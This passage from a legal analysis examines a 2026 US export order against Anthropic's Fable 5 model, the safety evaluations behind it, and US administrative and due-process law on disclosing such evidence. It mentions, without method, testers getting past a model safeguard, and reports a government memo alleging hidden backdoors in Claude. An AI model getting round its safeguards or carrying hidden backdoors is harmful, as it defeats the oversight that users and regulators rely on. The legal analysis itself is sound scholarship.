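The fullest official explanation came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, at a hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about the reported call from Jassy, which he would neither confirm nor deny. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

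Kessler may have meant that CAISI tested the model and BIS acted on the result. That would make a CAISI report the basis of the order, which fits poorly with Transformer's account that CAISI has little influence, though that account could be wrong. He may instead have meant a broader judgement about who might obtain the model and what they would do with it. Lutnick's references to "diversion" suggest the broader meaning. Officials would probably rely on intelligence reports to judge whether a foreign intelligence service is likely to obtain the model, since testing can only show what the model is able to do, such as write attack code.

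Anthropic's main complaint was about evidence. In its statement on the night of the order, it said Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It had, however, reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. The company said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, but that this order did not meet that standard.

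Anthropic did not say who gave it the report. If Amazon did, Anthropic could answer the evidence within hours only because the report's author was its investor and business partner. A developer without such a connection would have had only what officials told it by phone.

The sides agree that a tester got past at least one safeguard. They disagree about how much that matters and about how Anthropic responded when officials called. Rozenshtein argues that the department would have to show that Anthropic's protections were inadequate to justify blocking all foreign access. If he is right, the favourable tests of Fable 5's safeguards bear directly on whether the order was justified, as Report B does in the hypothetical case.

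### Which evaluations were relied on, considered or commissioned

| Evaluation | Did the US government commission it? | Did US officials have it by 12 June? | Had Anthropic seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government's pre-release testing | Yes | At least the testing agency did | It knew the outcome; unclear whether it had a full report |
| UK AISI's pre-release testing | No, a British body did the work | Unknown | Yes, at least the main findings |
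| Private organisations' pre-release testing | Apparently not | Unknown | It knew the outcome |
| Amazon's report | Unknown | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Yes, by the evening of 12 June |
| CAISI's reported test days before the order | Yes, if it took place | Reportedly, at least CAISI's head | Unknown |
| Anthropic's comparison tests | No | Officials heard the argument by phone; full results came later | Yes, as their author |
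| CAISI's test of the new safeguards | Yes | No, it came later | It knew the conclusion |

No evaluation in the table is confirmed as a basis for the order, because Lutnick did not name one. Amazon's report is the strongest candidate, since Sacks described its central finding as the trigger and Anthropic wrote that the order came after the government learned of it. Kessler's testimony points to a government evaluation, either instead of Amazon's report or in addition to it. Anthropic had to infer which document had been used against it, whereas the developer in the hypothetical case knows that it has to answer Report A.

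Whether Amazon's report counts as a commissioned evaluation depends on who asked for it. Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Politico quoted an unnamed source as saying that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. This could mean that officials requested a test, or only that they asked a large cloud company for its opinion. Amazon said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. If the government did not ask for the test, it may have restricted the models based on a private company's report, without using any evaluation it had commissioned.

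The "considered" category is harder still, because it depends on who made the decision. Lutnick signed the letter, but the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that White House officials including Bessent decided to cut off access and that President Trump then approved. If Lutnick made the decision, the test results considered would be those that reached him. If the White House did, the people who decided may never have seen a CAISI report in the Commerce Department's files, but they would have had an account that Jassy gave Bessent by phone. The government has not published a list of what Lutnick had before him or a statement of which officials took part.

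Written reports from companies other than Amazon are the least certain to exist. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround, but Axios mentioned only calls from the other companies.

On 18 June, while the order was still in force, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the missing information in a letter published as the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked him to explain the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order, and to identify the agencies, contractors or outside evaluators that helped prepare them. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models to the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the concern and a chance to fix it. They wanted answers by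 26 June.

On 3 August, five weeks after the controls ended, five senators still described the original concern as "undisclosed" in a letter to Lutnick and other officials (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked what process a company has for rebutting such a finding, including notice, an opportunity to submit technical evidence, and a route of appeal. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

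## What counts as the agency's record in US courts

The senators asked how a company can rebut a finding. For most federal decisions, the answer starts with the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), under which agencies have two separate duties to disclose evidence. An agency making a general rule must publish the studies it relies on early enough for people to comment on them. An agency defending a rule or an order in court must give the judges the material it had when it decided. However, Congress excluded export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, from nearly all of these requirements.

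### Publishing the studies behind a rule

The duty to publish studies grew out of a dispute over a dust limit for cement plants. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited dust from new plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln. The EPA said it had based the limit on tests at existing plants, but it released the details only in April 1972, four months after adopting the rule. A cement company then asked an engineer to check the main test. The EPA had reported about 0.20 pounds per ton, but he calculated about 0.40, which would mean that the plant used to show the limit was achievable had exceeded it.

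The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, decided the case, Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus, in 1973. The judges sent the rule back for the EPA to answer the engineer, but did not decide whether he was right. They also held that an agency should not make rules from data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, took a similar view in United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products (1977). The Food and Drug Administration had set heating and salt requirements for smoked fish to prevent botulism, without telling the industry which scientific data it was using. The judges refused to enforce the rule against a company that smoked whitefish. They reasoned that people who can't see the data can't comment on it usefully, so withholding it is close to refusing comments.

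In both cases, the industry needed to see the methods as well as the results, as a developer would with an AI evaluation.

The D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008) concerned studies that an agency had published with parts blacked out. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had made a rule allowing internet service over electric power lines, a technology that can interfere with amateur radio. It called the risk of interference small and manageable, partly because of five field studies by its own engineers. It released the studies after adopting the rule and blacked out passages that it described as preliminary results and staff opinions. One of the blacked-out pages still had its heading, "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL" (high-frequency broadband over power lines).

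The judges read the full pages in private and ordered the FCC to release them for comment. They held that an agency can disagree with part of a study it relies on and explain why, but can't publish the parts it likes and hide the rest. The radio operators had to prove only that they had something useful to say about the hidden passages, not that those passages would have changed the rule.

The FCC then released the pages. The radio operators' league, now called ARRL, reported that one study had found "virtually no decay" in emissions 230 metres from the device that put the signal on the line. ARRL had sued the FCC and chose which lines to quote, but the finding still looks awkward for an agency that had called the risk manageable.

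Under this ruling, an agency that based a rule on a test like UK AISI's Zero Energy could not publish the models' success rate while blacking out the paragraph about the misconfigured router. The ruling might not apply if the paragraph were classified, because the judges noted that the FCC had raised no other confidentiality concern.

If the agency in the hypothetical case had made a general rule for all frontier models instead of an order against one developer, it would have had to publish Report A, including the methods, but not Reports B or C, because it didn't rely on them. Judge David Tatel agreed with the majority in the FCC case but wrote separately that agencies can leave out a staff study "simply by declining to rely on" it. An agency can therefore publish only the report that supports its rule, as long as it publishes all of that report. It might not have to publish even that for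 a security rule, since the APA exempts rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function" from public comment.

### Kavanaugh's objection

Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, was one of the D.C. Circuit judges on the FCC case. He agreed that precedent obliged the FCC to release the pages, but thought the precedent was wrong. Section 553 of the APA, which governs rulemaking, requires only a notice, a comment period and a "concise general statement" explaining the final rule, and does not mention studies or data.

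Kavanaugh's main authority was Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1978), decided five years after Portland Cement. The D.C. Circuit had overturned a rule on nuclear waste because it found the agency's procedures inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that section 553 sets the maximum procedure that judges may impose on rulemaking. Kavanaugh concluded that the Portland Cement duty conflicted with that holding, although he accepted that the duty might sometimes make sense as policy. He also complained that judges had turned a simple process into a "laborious, seemingly never-ending" one.

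The majority replied that the procedures in Vermont Yankee had no basis in any statute, whereas Congress gave the public a right to comment. If people can't comment usefully on a technical rule without seeing its technical basis, a judge who orders disclosure is enforcing section 553, not adding to it. The majority's argument seems to me the better one on fairness, but Kavanaugh's reading of the text is simpler.

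Brooker (2020) notes that some scholars share Kavanaugh's view, including the law professors Jack Beermann and Gary Lawson. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the Portland Cement duty. The duty may not last, because in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015) the Court rejected another requirement that the D.C. Circuit had added to rulemaking, again relying on Vermont Yankee. For now, the D.C. Circuit still applies the duty. In 2023 it threw out a safety standard for window blinds partly because the Consumer Product Safety Commission had not released the incident data behind it.

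### What the judges must see

The duty to give judges the record has a firmer basis in the APA's text, because section 706 requires them to review "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party".

The leading case on what counts as the agency's record is Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a park in Memphis without giving formal reasons. When opponents sued, the government defended the decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that these were not enough, and that judges must review the full record before the Secretary when he decided.

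In the D.C. Circuit's *Walter O. Boswell Memorial Hospital v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1984), hospitals challenged a change in how Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, paid them for malpractice insurance. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had cited a single study, in which the consulting firm Westat examined claims that insurers closed during four months of 1976. Only 32% of these claims were against hospitals, and 63% were against physicians. Westat had warned about the study's limits in its report and again, more strongly, in a memorandum to HHS.

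The trial court upheld the change without seeing that memorandum. HHS had submitted only one internal memo, and the hospitals had added the documents they had. HHS later compiled the full record, which filled eleven volumes.

The appeals court held that judges should have "neither more nor less information than did the agency when it made its decision". If they could have less, an agency could withhold evidence that hurts its case, and its opponents couldn't object to the omission of a document they didn't know existed. If they could have more, they might blame officials for not knowing something nobody knew at the time, or allow the agency to defend its decision with evidence it found afterwards.

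The case went back to the trial court, which examined the full record and struck down the rule it had previously upheld (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Walter O. Boswell Memorial Hosp. v. Heckler* (1985)). The missing documents were one reason, but by then the appeals court had also explained in detail what was wrong with the rule, and many other courts had rejected it.

The ban on later evidence can hurt developers too. Even under ordinary APA review, a court would not normally use Anthropic's full comparison tests or CAISI's test of the new safeguards to judge whether the June 2026 order was reasonable, because both came after it.

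Courts have also decided which documents were "before" an agency. In Thompson v. Department of Labor (1989), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, counted everything that decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered", even evidence against the agency's position. The Tenth Circuit used nearly the same test in 1993. The word "indirectly" matters because senior officials seldom read technical reports. A Secretary who signs an order after reading a two-page memo has indirectly considered the reports that staff used to write it.

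Report A is clearly in the record under this test. Report B should be too, since staff put it in the official's briefing folder. Boswell is a close parallel because the missing memorandum there also came from an outside contractor and weakened the case for the decision.

The government could cite Tatel's remark about declining to rely on a study, since the remark addressed the court record as well as public comment. But Tatel was writing only for himself, he was discussing internal staff studies, and he relied on Boswell in the same opinion. Agencies can also leave documents containing internal advice out of the record, but a contractor's test results don't fit that description well.

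Even with Report B in the record, the developer could lose, because the judges would ask whether the official had a reasonable answer to it. "A determined attacker will get around the safeguards" might be one, but the official had to give that reason when making the decision, because the government's lawyers can't add it later. Since the order doesn't mention Report B, the judges could well send the order back for a better explanation.

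### Challenging an incomplete record

The agency compiles the record and certifies that it is complete. Judges presume that officials did this properly, and the Tenth Circuit requires "clear evidence" to show otherwise. In the federal trial court in Washington, a challenger must identify the missing documents and offer concrete, non-speculative evidence that the agency considered them, according to Midpage's summary of *Charleston Area Medical Center v. Burwell* (2016), a suit over Medicare payments.

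This evidence is hard to find without already having the document or some trace of it. Midpage also summarises an earlier Medicare case, brought by District Hospital Partners, in which the judge ordered HHS to add an interim rule to the record because it was public, it went against the department's position, and officials had probably considered it. The judge refused to add a witness's testimony because there was too little concrete evidence that the department had considered it. HHS also didn't have to list the internal documents it was withholding, so the hospitals couldn't use such a list to look for gaps.

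In the hypothetical case, an email attaching Report B to the official's briefing would probably be enough, but a general belief that the agency must have commissioned more than one test would not.

Adding a document that was before the agency is called completing the record. Judges are more reluctant to go beyond the record by considering material the agency did not have. In City of Dania Beach v. FAA (2010), the D.C. Circuit described three situations that may justify adding material. The agency may have deliberately or negligently left out documents that hurt its case, the judges may need background information to tell whether it considered the relevant factors, or the agency may have explained its decision too poorly for them to review it.

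A challenger doesn't always have to show bad faith to have documents added to the record. In *Kent County v. EPA* (1992), the D.C. Circuit made the EPA add documents about its own experts' position on a central question, although nothing indicated that the agency had left them out on purpose. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record on Anthropic's supply-chain label "slim" and granted a motion to supplement it.

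Judges are even more reluctant to allow discovery, in which one side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. If officials gave formal reasons at the time, Overton Park requires "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before judges inquire into the officials' thinking.

The best-known recent example is Department of Commerce v. New York (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. After opponents sued, he added a memo to the record disclosing that he had been considering the question well before that request.

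The trial judge then ordered the government to complete the record, which added more than 12,000 pages, and also allowed discovery. The Supreme Court held that the judge had allowed discovery too early, but that the new pages later justified it. They showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his term and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. By five votes to four, the Court found that the stated reason did not match the evidence and sent the decision back.

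A developer could use this case if it had evidence that an agency's stated reason was a pretext. Conflicting reports alone would not show that, because an official may honestly find one report more convincing than another. Emails showing that the official decided to punish the company and then asked staff for a report to justify it would be much stronger evidence. In an ordinary APA case, a challenger might have used discovery to test David Sacks's denial that the June order had anything to do with the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic.

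The government can also ask a court to decide whether it has the power to review the agency's decision before ordering a fuller record. In a 2017 case about ending DACA, a programme that protects some immigrants who came to the country as children, the Supreme Court agreed with the government that the trial judge had to rule on its claim that the decision was unreviewable before requiring more documents. That claim is especially strong in export control cases.

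### Decisions about one company

The duty to publish studies applies only to rulemaking. An order against one developer is an adjudication, and the APA requires very little of the agency before it issues the order, unless another statute requires a trial-like hearing.

The main case is Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV (1990). The corporation, a federal agency that insures private pensions, ordered the bankrupt steelmaker LTV to take back responsibility for pension plans that the agency had terminated. An appeals court set the order aside, partly because the agency had not told LTV what material it would rely on or given it an adequate chance to reply. The Supreme Court reversed, finding no such requirement in the APA or the pension statute and, citing Vermont Yankee, said that judges could not add one. Section 555 of the APA sets the minimum procedures for this kind of decision,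 mainly the right to a lawyer and to a brief statement of the reasons if the agency denies a party's request.

If an agency proposed a rule requiring certain safeguards on every frontier model, the whole industry could read Report A and comment on it. But a single company ordered to withdraw its model would have no general right under the APA to see the report first, even though it would have far more at stake. The best defence of this difference is that an agency may need to stop a dangerous product within days, while a comment period usually takes weeks.

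The record requirement in section 706 does apply to orders against one company. The developer in the example should therefore see Reports A and B, but only after it sues and the agency files the record. By then its model may have been off the market for months. To see the reports earlier, it would have to rely on a more specific statute or regulation, or on the constitutional guarantee of due process.

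### A report held by a sister office

Report C is the hardest case because the official never saw it. Suppose the testing office belongs to the same department as the official, as CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both belong to the Commerce Department.

The developer would argue that the department made the decision and had Report C. Congress often gives a power to the Secretary, who can ask any office for its files. If a report counts as part of the record only once somebody forwards it, a department has a reason to leave unwelcome results with the testers. Kent County gives the developer some support, since the court wanted to see the position of the agency's own experts.

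The government would answer that judges are reviewing why officials made a decision, and a report those officials had not read can't have influenced it. It would add that large departments hold millions of documents, so no one could certify a record that had to contain every relevant one. A trial judge in Washington accepted this reasoning in Pacific Shores v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2006), holding that a document isn't "before" an agency merely because the agency has it somewhere.

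If Report C never left the testing office, and nobody passed on its findings, I think the government would win. But if a tester summarised the results by phone for the staff who drafted the order, the developer could argue that the official had "indirectly" considered the report. If a standing procedure required the office to send its results and someone forgot, the developer could argue that the agency had negligently left the report out of the record.

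Public testimony can show whether an agency indirectly considered a document. If Jeffrey Kessler's remark to Congress about CAISI's role meant that BIS acted on a CAISI assessment of Fable 5, BIS indirectly considered that assessment, even if nobody there read the full report.

The developer could also argue that restricting a model without asking the department's own testers was arbitrary. The Supreme Court held in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983) that an agency acts arbitrarily if it "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". If the developer won on this ground, the agency might have to investigate again, but the developer wouldn't necessarily get a copy of Report C.

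### Why export controls are different

Little of this would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 excludes decisions under the Act from most of the APA, with narrow exceptions (50 U.S.C. 4821(a)). The excluded parts include section 553, the basis of the duty to publish studies; section 555, which sets the minimum for adjudication; and section 706, which requires review of the whole record. The exclusion does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act.

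One reason for this is that export officials may have to act quickly on secret intelligence about foreign buyers. Moloney (2025) wants to protect BIS's power to respond to new threats but finds that its listings of foreign companies often lack transparency and receive only limited judicial review.

Congress has treated some security decisions differently. In 2024, according to the D.C. Circuit (2026), it changed the law on a Defense Department list of companies with ties to China's military. The department must now give a justification for each company on the public part of the list, and Congress added a provision on classified information for court reviews of listings.

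A company facing an export control can still claim that the agency violated the Constitution or acted *ultra vires* (beyond its legal powers). The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard it is to win an ultra vires claim. The Commerce Department had accused Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, of using forced labour by members of Muslim minorities, and had put it on the Entity List of foreign parties that generally can't receive US exports. Changji denied the accusation.

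Changji argued that the part of the Act that covers the list referred to threats such as weapons and terrorism, not human rights. The judges replied that a catch-all clause lets the Secretary take other actions needed to carry out the Act, and that protecting human rights is one of the Act's stated purposes. To win, Changji had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the Act, which takes more than an ordinary misreading of the law.

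Changji also argued that Commerce had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" to justify a listing. The judges doubted that breaking a regulation could make an action ultra vires. Even if it could, they would not examine the evidence or the quality of Commerce's explanation, because that would largely recreate the review that Congress had excluded. They compared the claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The Supreme Court repeated the comparison in 2025 in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas, another ultra vires case.

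If the order in the hypothetical case were an export control, it would hardly matter in an ultra vires case that Report B was in the official's folder. The judges would not ask whether the evidence supported the order, so they would have little reason to look at a record. A developer would probably lose even if it could show that Reports B and C both contradicted Report A.

A challenger therefore has to argue about the law. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied partly on section 4817 of the Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown points out that BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS didn't already have it.

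These arguments would be good in an ordinary case, but advisory opinions are not statutes, and the judges in Changji rejected a similar argument based on a pending bill.

Section 4817 may give a challenger a stronger argument. It requires the government to identify the technologies through an interagency process that includes public comment. Kessler told Congress that the order against Anthropic had not gone through interagency review, so a challenger could argue that Commerce skipped a step the statute requires. The government could reply that it had already asked in 2018 for comments on AI as an emerging technology. It could also rely on the letter's other basis, the regulation on diversion to foreign military intelligence.

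### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a small Anthropic customer based in San Jose, brought the first known court challenge to the June order. It sued in the federal trial court in Washington on 23 June 2026, and Anthropic was not a party. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada.

According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion called the harm to its business "existential", asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction while the case continued. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the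 main basis for US economic sanctions. Because of section 4821, the APA claim would probably have failed unless Legion could show that the order did not actually exercise export control powers.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a case as moot when there is no longer an order to set aside, so the suit probably could not produce a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

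Legion could have argued that the government should not escape review by dropping an order that it remains free to issue again. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in FBI v. Fikre (2024), where officials had removed a man from the No Fly List after he sued. But Legion would still have had to meet the ultra vires standard. Its main claims were about the limits of the government's powers, so it could have won without the Commerce Department having to produce any evaluations.

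## The right to see and answer the evidence under the US Constitution

Congress excluded export controls from most of the APA, but the Constitution still applies to them. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. Since 2001 the D.C. Circuit has held that, before they act, officials must normally hand over the unclassified evidence they plan to rely on. A developer could use this rule to get Report A before an order takes effect. Reports B and C would be harder to get because the agency doesn't rely on them.

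### When due process applies

Judges first ask whether the government is taking away a protected interest. If it isn't, the Constitution requires no procedure at all.

Property, for this purpose, means something a person is legally entitled to keep. In Board of Regents v. Roth (1972), a state university hired a teacher for one year and then declined to renew his contract without giving reasons. The Supreme Court held that he had no property interest in a second year, because neither his contract nor state law entitled him to one.

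Liberty includes the freedom to follow a lawful occupation and, in some cases, a person's reputation. In Wisconsin v. Constantineau (1971), a police chief put up notices in liquor shops that named a woman as an excessive drinker and made it illegal to sell her alcohol. The Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing first. In Paul v. Davis (1976), police had circulated a flyer naming a man as an active shoplifter, and he lost because the flyer hurt his reputation without changing his legal rights. Under the resulting "stigma-plus" test, a person must show damage to reputation plus either the loss of a legal right or a stigma so severe that it largely shuts them out of their trade.

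Companies count as persons under the Fifth Amendment, but a foreign company with no presence in the United States generally can't invoke it. Due process also doesn't entitle anyone to a hearing before the government makes a general rule. In Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization (1915), Colorado had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and the Supreme Court held that individual owners had no right to be heard first. A developer could therefore claim a right to be heard on an order that singles out its model, but not on a rule that requires the same safeguards of all developers.

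### How much process is due

If there is a protected interest, judges use the balancing test from Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) to decide what procedure is required. George Eldridge received federal disability benefits until officials concluded, partly from medical reports, that he could work again. They sent him their reasons and let him reply in writing before they stopped the payments. He argued that they should have given him an in-person hearing first.

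The Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much extra procedure would help, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure. The Court thought a live hearing would add little, because disability decisions depend mostly on doctors' written reports. It also noted that a claimant's representative could see all the information the agency had relied on.

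Like the medical reports in Eldridge's case, AI evaluations are written and technical, so judges would probably not require a hearing with live witnesses before an agency restricts a model. But the Court described those reports as routine, standard and unbiased, whereas evaluators have not yet agreed on how to test frontier models, and a token limit or a setup error can change the result. Letting the developer read the report and reply in writing would catch many such mistakes, and it would take the agency little work, since the report already exists. The main drawback is delay, which matters a great deal if people are already using the model to attack networks.

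### From Greene to Hesai

The idea that the government must show its evidence is older than the balancing test. William Greene managed a company that made equipment for the armed forces. He lost his security clearance in 1953, and then his job, after officials accused him of associating with communists. He had hearings but could not read the reports against him or question the informants behind them.

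In Greene v. McElroy (1959), the Supreme Court ruled in Greene's favour. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when government action seriously injures someone and depends on findings of fact, "the evidence used to prove the Government's case must be disclosed to the individual". However, the Court did not rule on what the Constitution requires. It decided the case on the narrower ground that neither Congress nor the President had authorised hearings without these safeguards. Warren's statement also covers only the evidence that the government uses.

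The D.C. Circuit turned the idea into a constitutional rule in National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State (2001), usually called NCRI. The Secretary of State had designated two Iranian opposition groups as a single foreign terrorist organisation. The court held that she should have notified them of the planned designation, disclosed the unclassified material she proposed to rely on, and let them answer at least in writing. She could postpone these steps only if she showed a particular need to do so. In a related case in 2010, the court held that letting one of the groups submit its own evidence was not enough, because the group saw the government's evidence only after the decision.

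Ralls v. CFIUS (2014) applied the rule to a business. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm companies in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used for training. President Obama, advised by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls owned the companies under state law and could not lose them without seeing the unclassified evidence and having a chance to rebut it. The court required this even though the order came from the President and concerned national security.

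On 18 August 2026, a three-judge panel of the same court confirmed the rule in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). Hesai is a Chinese maker of lidar, the laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. The Defense Department put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024. That October, after Hesai sued, the department withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company, using new reasons and evidence that Hesai had no chance to answer beforehand.

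Hesai met the stigma-plus test because the label hurt its reputation and federal law bars listed companies from certain contracts, grants and loans. The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted, but the judges held that losing the right to be considered was enough. The department therefore owed Hesai notice, the unclassified materials it intended to rely on, and a chance to respond before the decision became final.

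The government also argued that advance notice would let listed companies hide their ties to the Chinese state, for example by moving assets into new entities. Judge Garcia found that the department had not explained how this would happen with Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the department was watching it. Finally, the government argued that the error did no harm because Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the result. The judges did not require Hesai to identify such evidence, because it had never had the chance to reply and they could not assume that a reply would have made no difference.

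Hesai won a new procedure but stayed on the list while the department carried it out. A developer that won in the same way might get Report A and a chance to answer it while its model stayed off the market.

Four days earlier the court had rejected a due process claim over the same list. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the drone maker DJI argued only that the label was damaging enough to shut it out of its business. DJI had lost some large customers but was still the market leader. The judges refused to consider the bar on government contracts, the point on which Hesai won, because DJI had not argued it properly on appeal.

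### Anthropic v. Department of War

Nine days after Hesai, federal judge Rita Lin applied the rule to an AI developer in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her ruling concerned Anthropic's supply-chain label, not the June export order. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

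On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that military contractors could not do business with it. The department's entire rationale was contained in a four-page memorandum written on the next business day by Under Secretary Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March.

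Anthropic received a letter about the designation on 4 March but learned the factual basis only after it sued on 9 March.

Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government's record did not explain how Anthropic could do any of this. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that a deployed model does not change and that the company has no access to it. Changing it requires training a new model, which the department and outside cloud providers test before approving. They give the model prompts that imitate real uses and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests.

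The government therefore had its own evaluations of the technology it was calling a risk, and it had approved the model after them. Yet the record did not mention this testing or explain why it would miss a hidden flaw. These evaluations resemble Reports B and C, except that the ruling does not establish whether Hegseth or his advisers saw any results. The record included a preliminary due diligence report by an outside vendor, dated the day before Hegseth's announcement, but Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Hegseth had cited.

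On due process, she held that Anthropic met the stigma-plus test because Hegseth had labelled it a security risk and the government had shut it out of federal work. She then applied the Mathews balance. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. The risk of error was high because the department had misunderstood how the technology worked, a mistake Anthropic could easily have corrected. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer defended Michael's claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

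She saw no emergency that would excuse acting first, since the department itself decided when to install a new model. Secrecy did not excuse it either, because the government had filed the whole record on the court's public docket.

Judge Lin also granted Anthropic's motion to consider evidence from outside the record. That evidence included a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, describing the department's testing. It also included an email that Michael sent Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She treated the email as evidence that the security concern was a pretext, but said she would have reached the same result without either document.

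Neither document was a government evaluation. Anthropic had asked, as a fallback, for an order making the government complete its record, which the judge denied as moot. As far as the ruling shows, Anthropic won without seeing the test results, because its staff already knew that the tests took place. A developer that didn't know about Report C would have no such knowledge to put in a declaration.

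She granted a permanent injunction and, unlike the judges in Hesai, set the designation aside immediately, because she had also found that the designation broke the supply-chain statute and punished Anthropic for protected speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government's earlier appeal, against a temporary injunction from March, was on hold until the D.C. Circuit decided a parallel case.

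### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the same dispute

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Challenges to that decision went directly to the D.C. Circuit as No. 26-1049, and the court ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Act covers any supplier who might "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive, and that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions, because the statute in that case requires an adversary with hostile intent.

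The due process rulings are harder to reconcile because they concern the same company and the same week. Katsas held that a chance to respond after the exclusion was enough, given the government's legitimate need to act quickly. Hegseth had formally found an urgent national security interest, and the country was at war. When the court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it stressed that it was reluctant to manage the department's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

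Judge Lin's view of the urgency seems more convincing on the facts she described. The department gave itself six months to remove Claude, and Michael was still trying to sign a contract after the designation. But replacing software across an army takes time, so an official could reasonably want to start immediately. An appeals court's judgment also carries more weight than a trial judge's. Judge Karen Henderson's dissent was mainly about the meaning of the statute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

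After this ruling, an agency that wants to avoid disclosing Report A in advance is likely to make a formal finding of urgency. The Commerce Department could have argued urgency in June 2026 more plausibly than the Defense Department could against Hesai, because anyone who learned the jailbreak could use it while Anthropic was preparing a reply. However, urgency only justifies postponing the process. Officials could have given Anthropic the unclassified evidence soon after the order, which lasted 18 days.

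### Whether a model release is a protected interest

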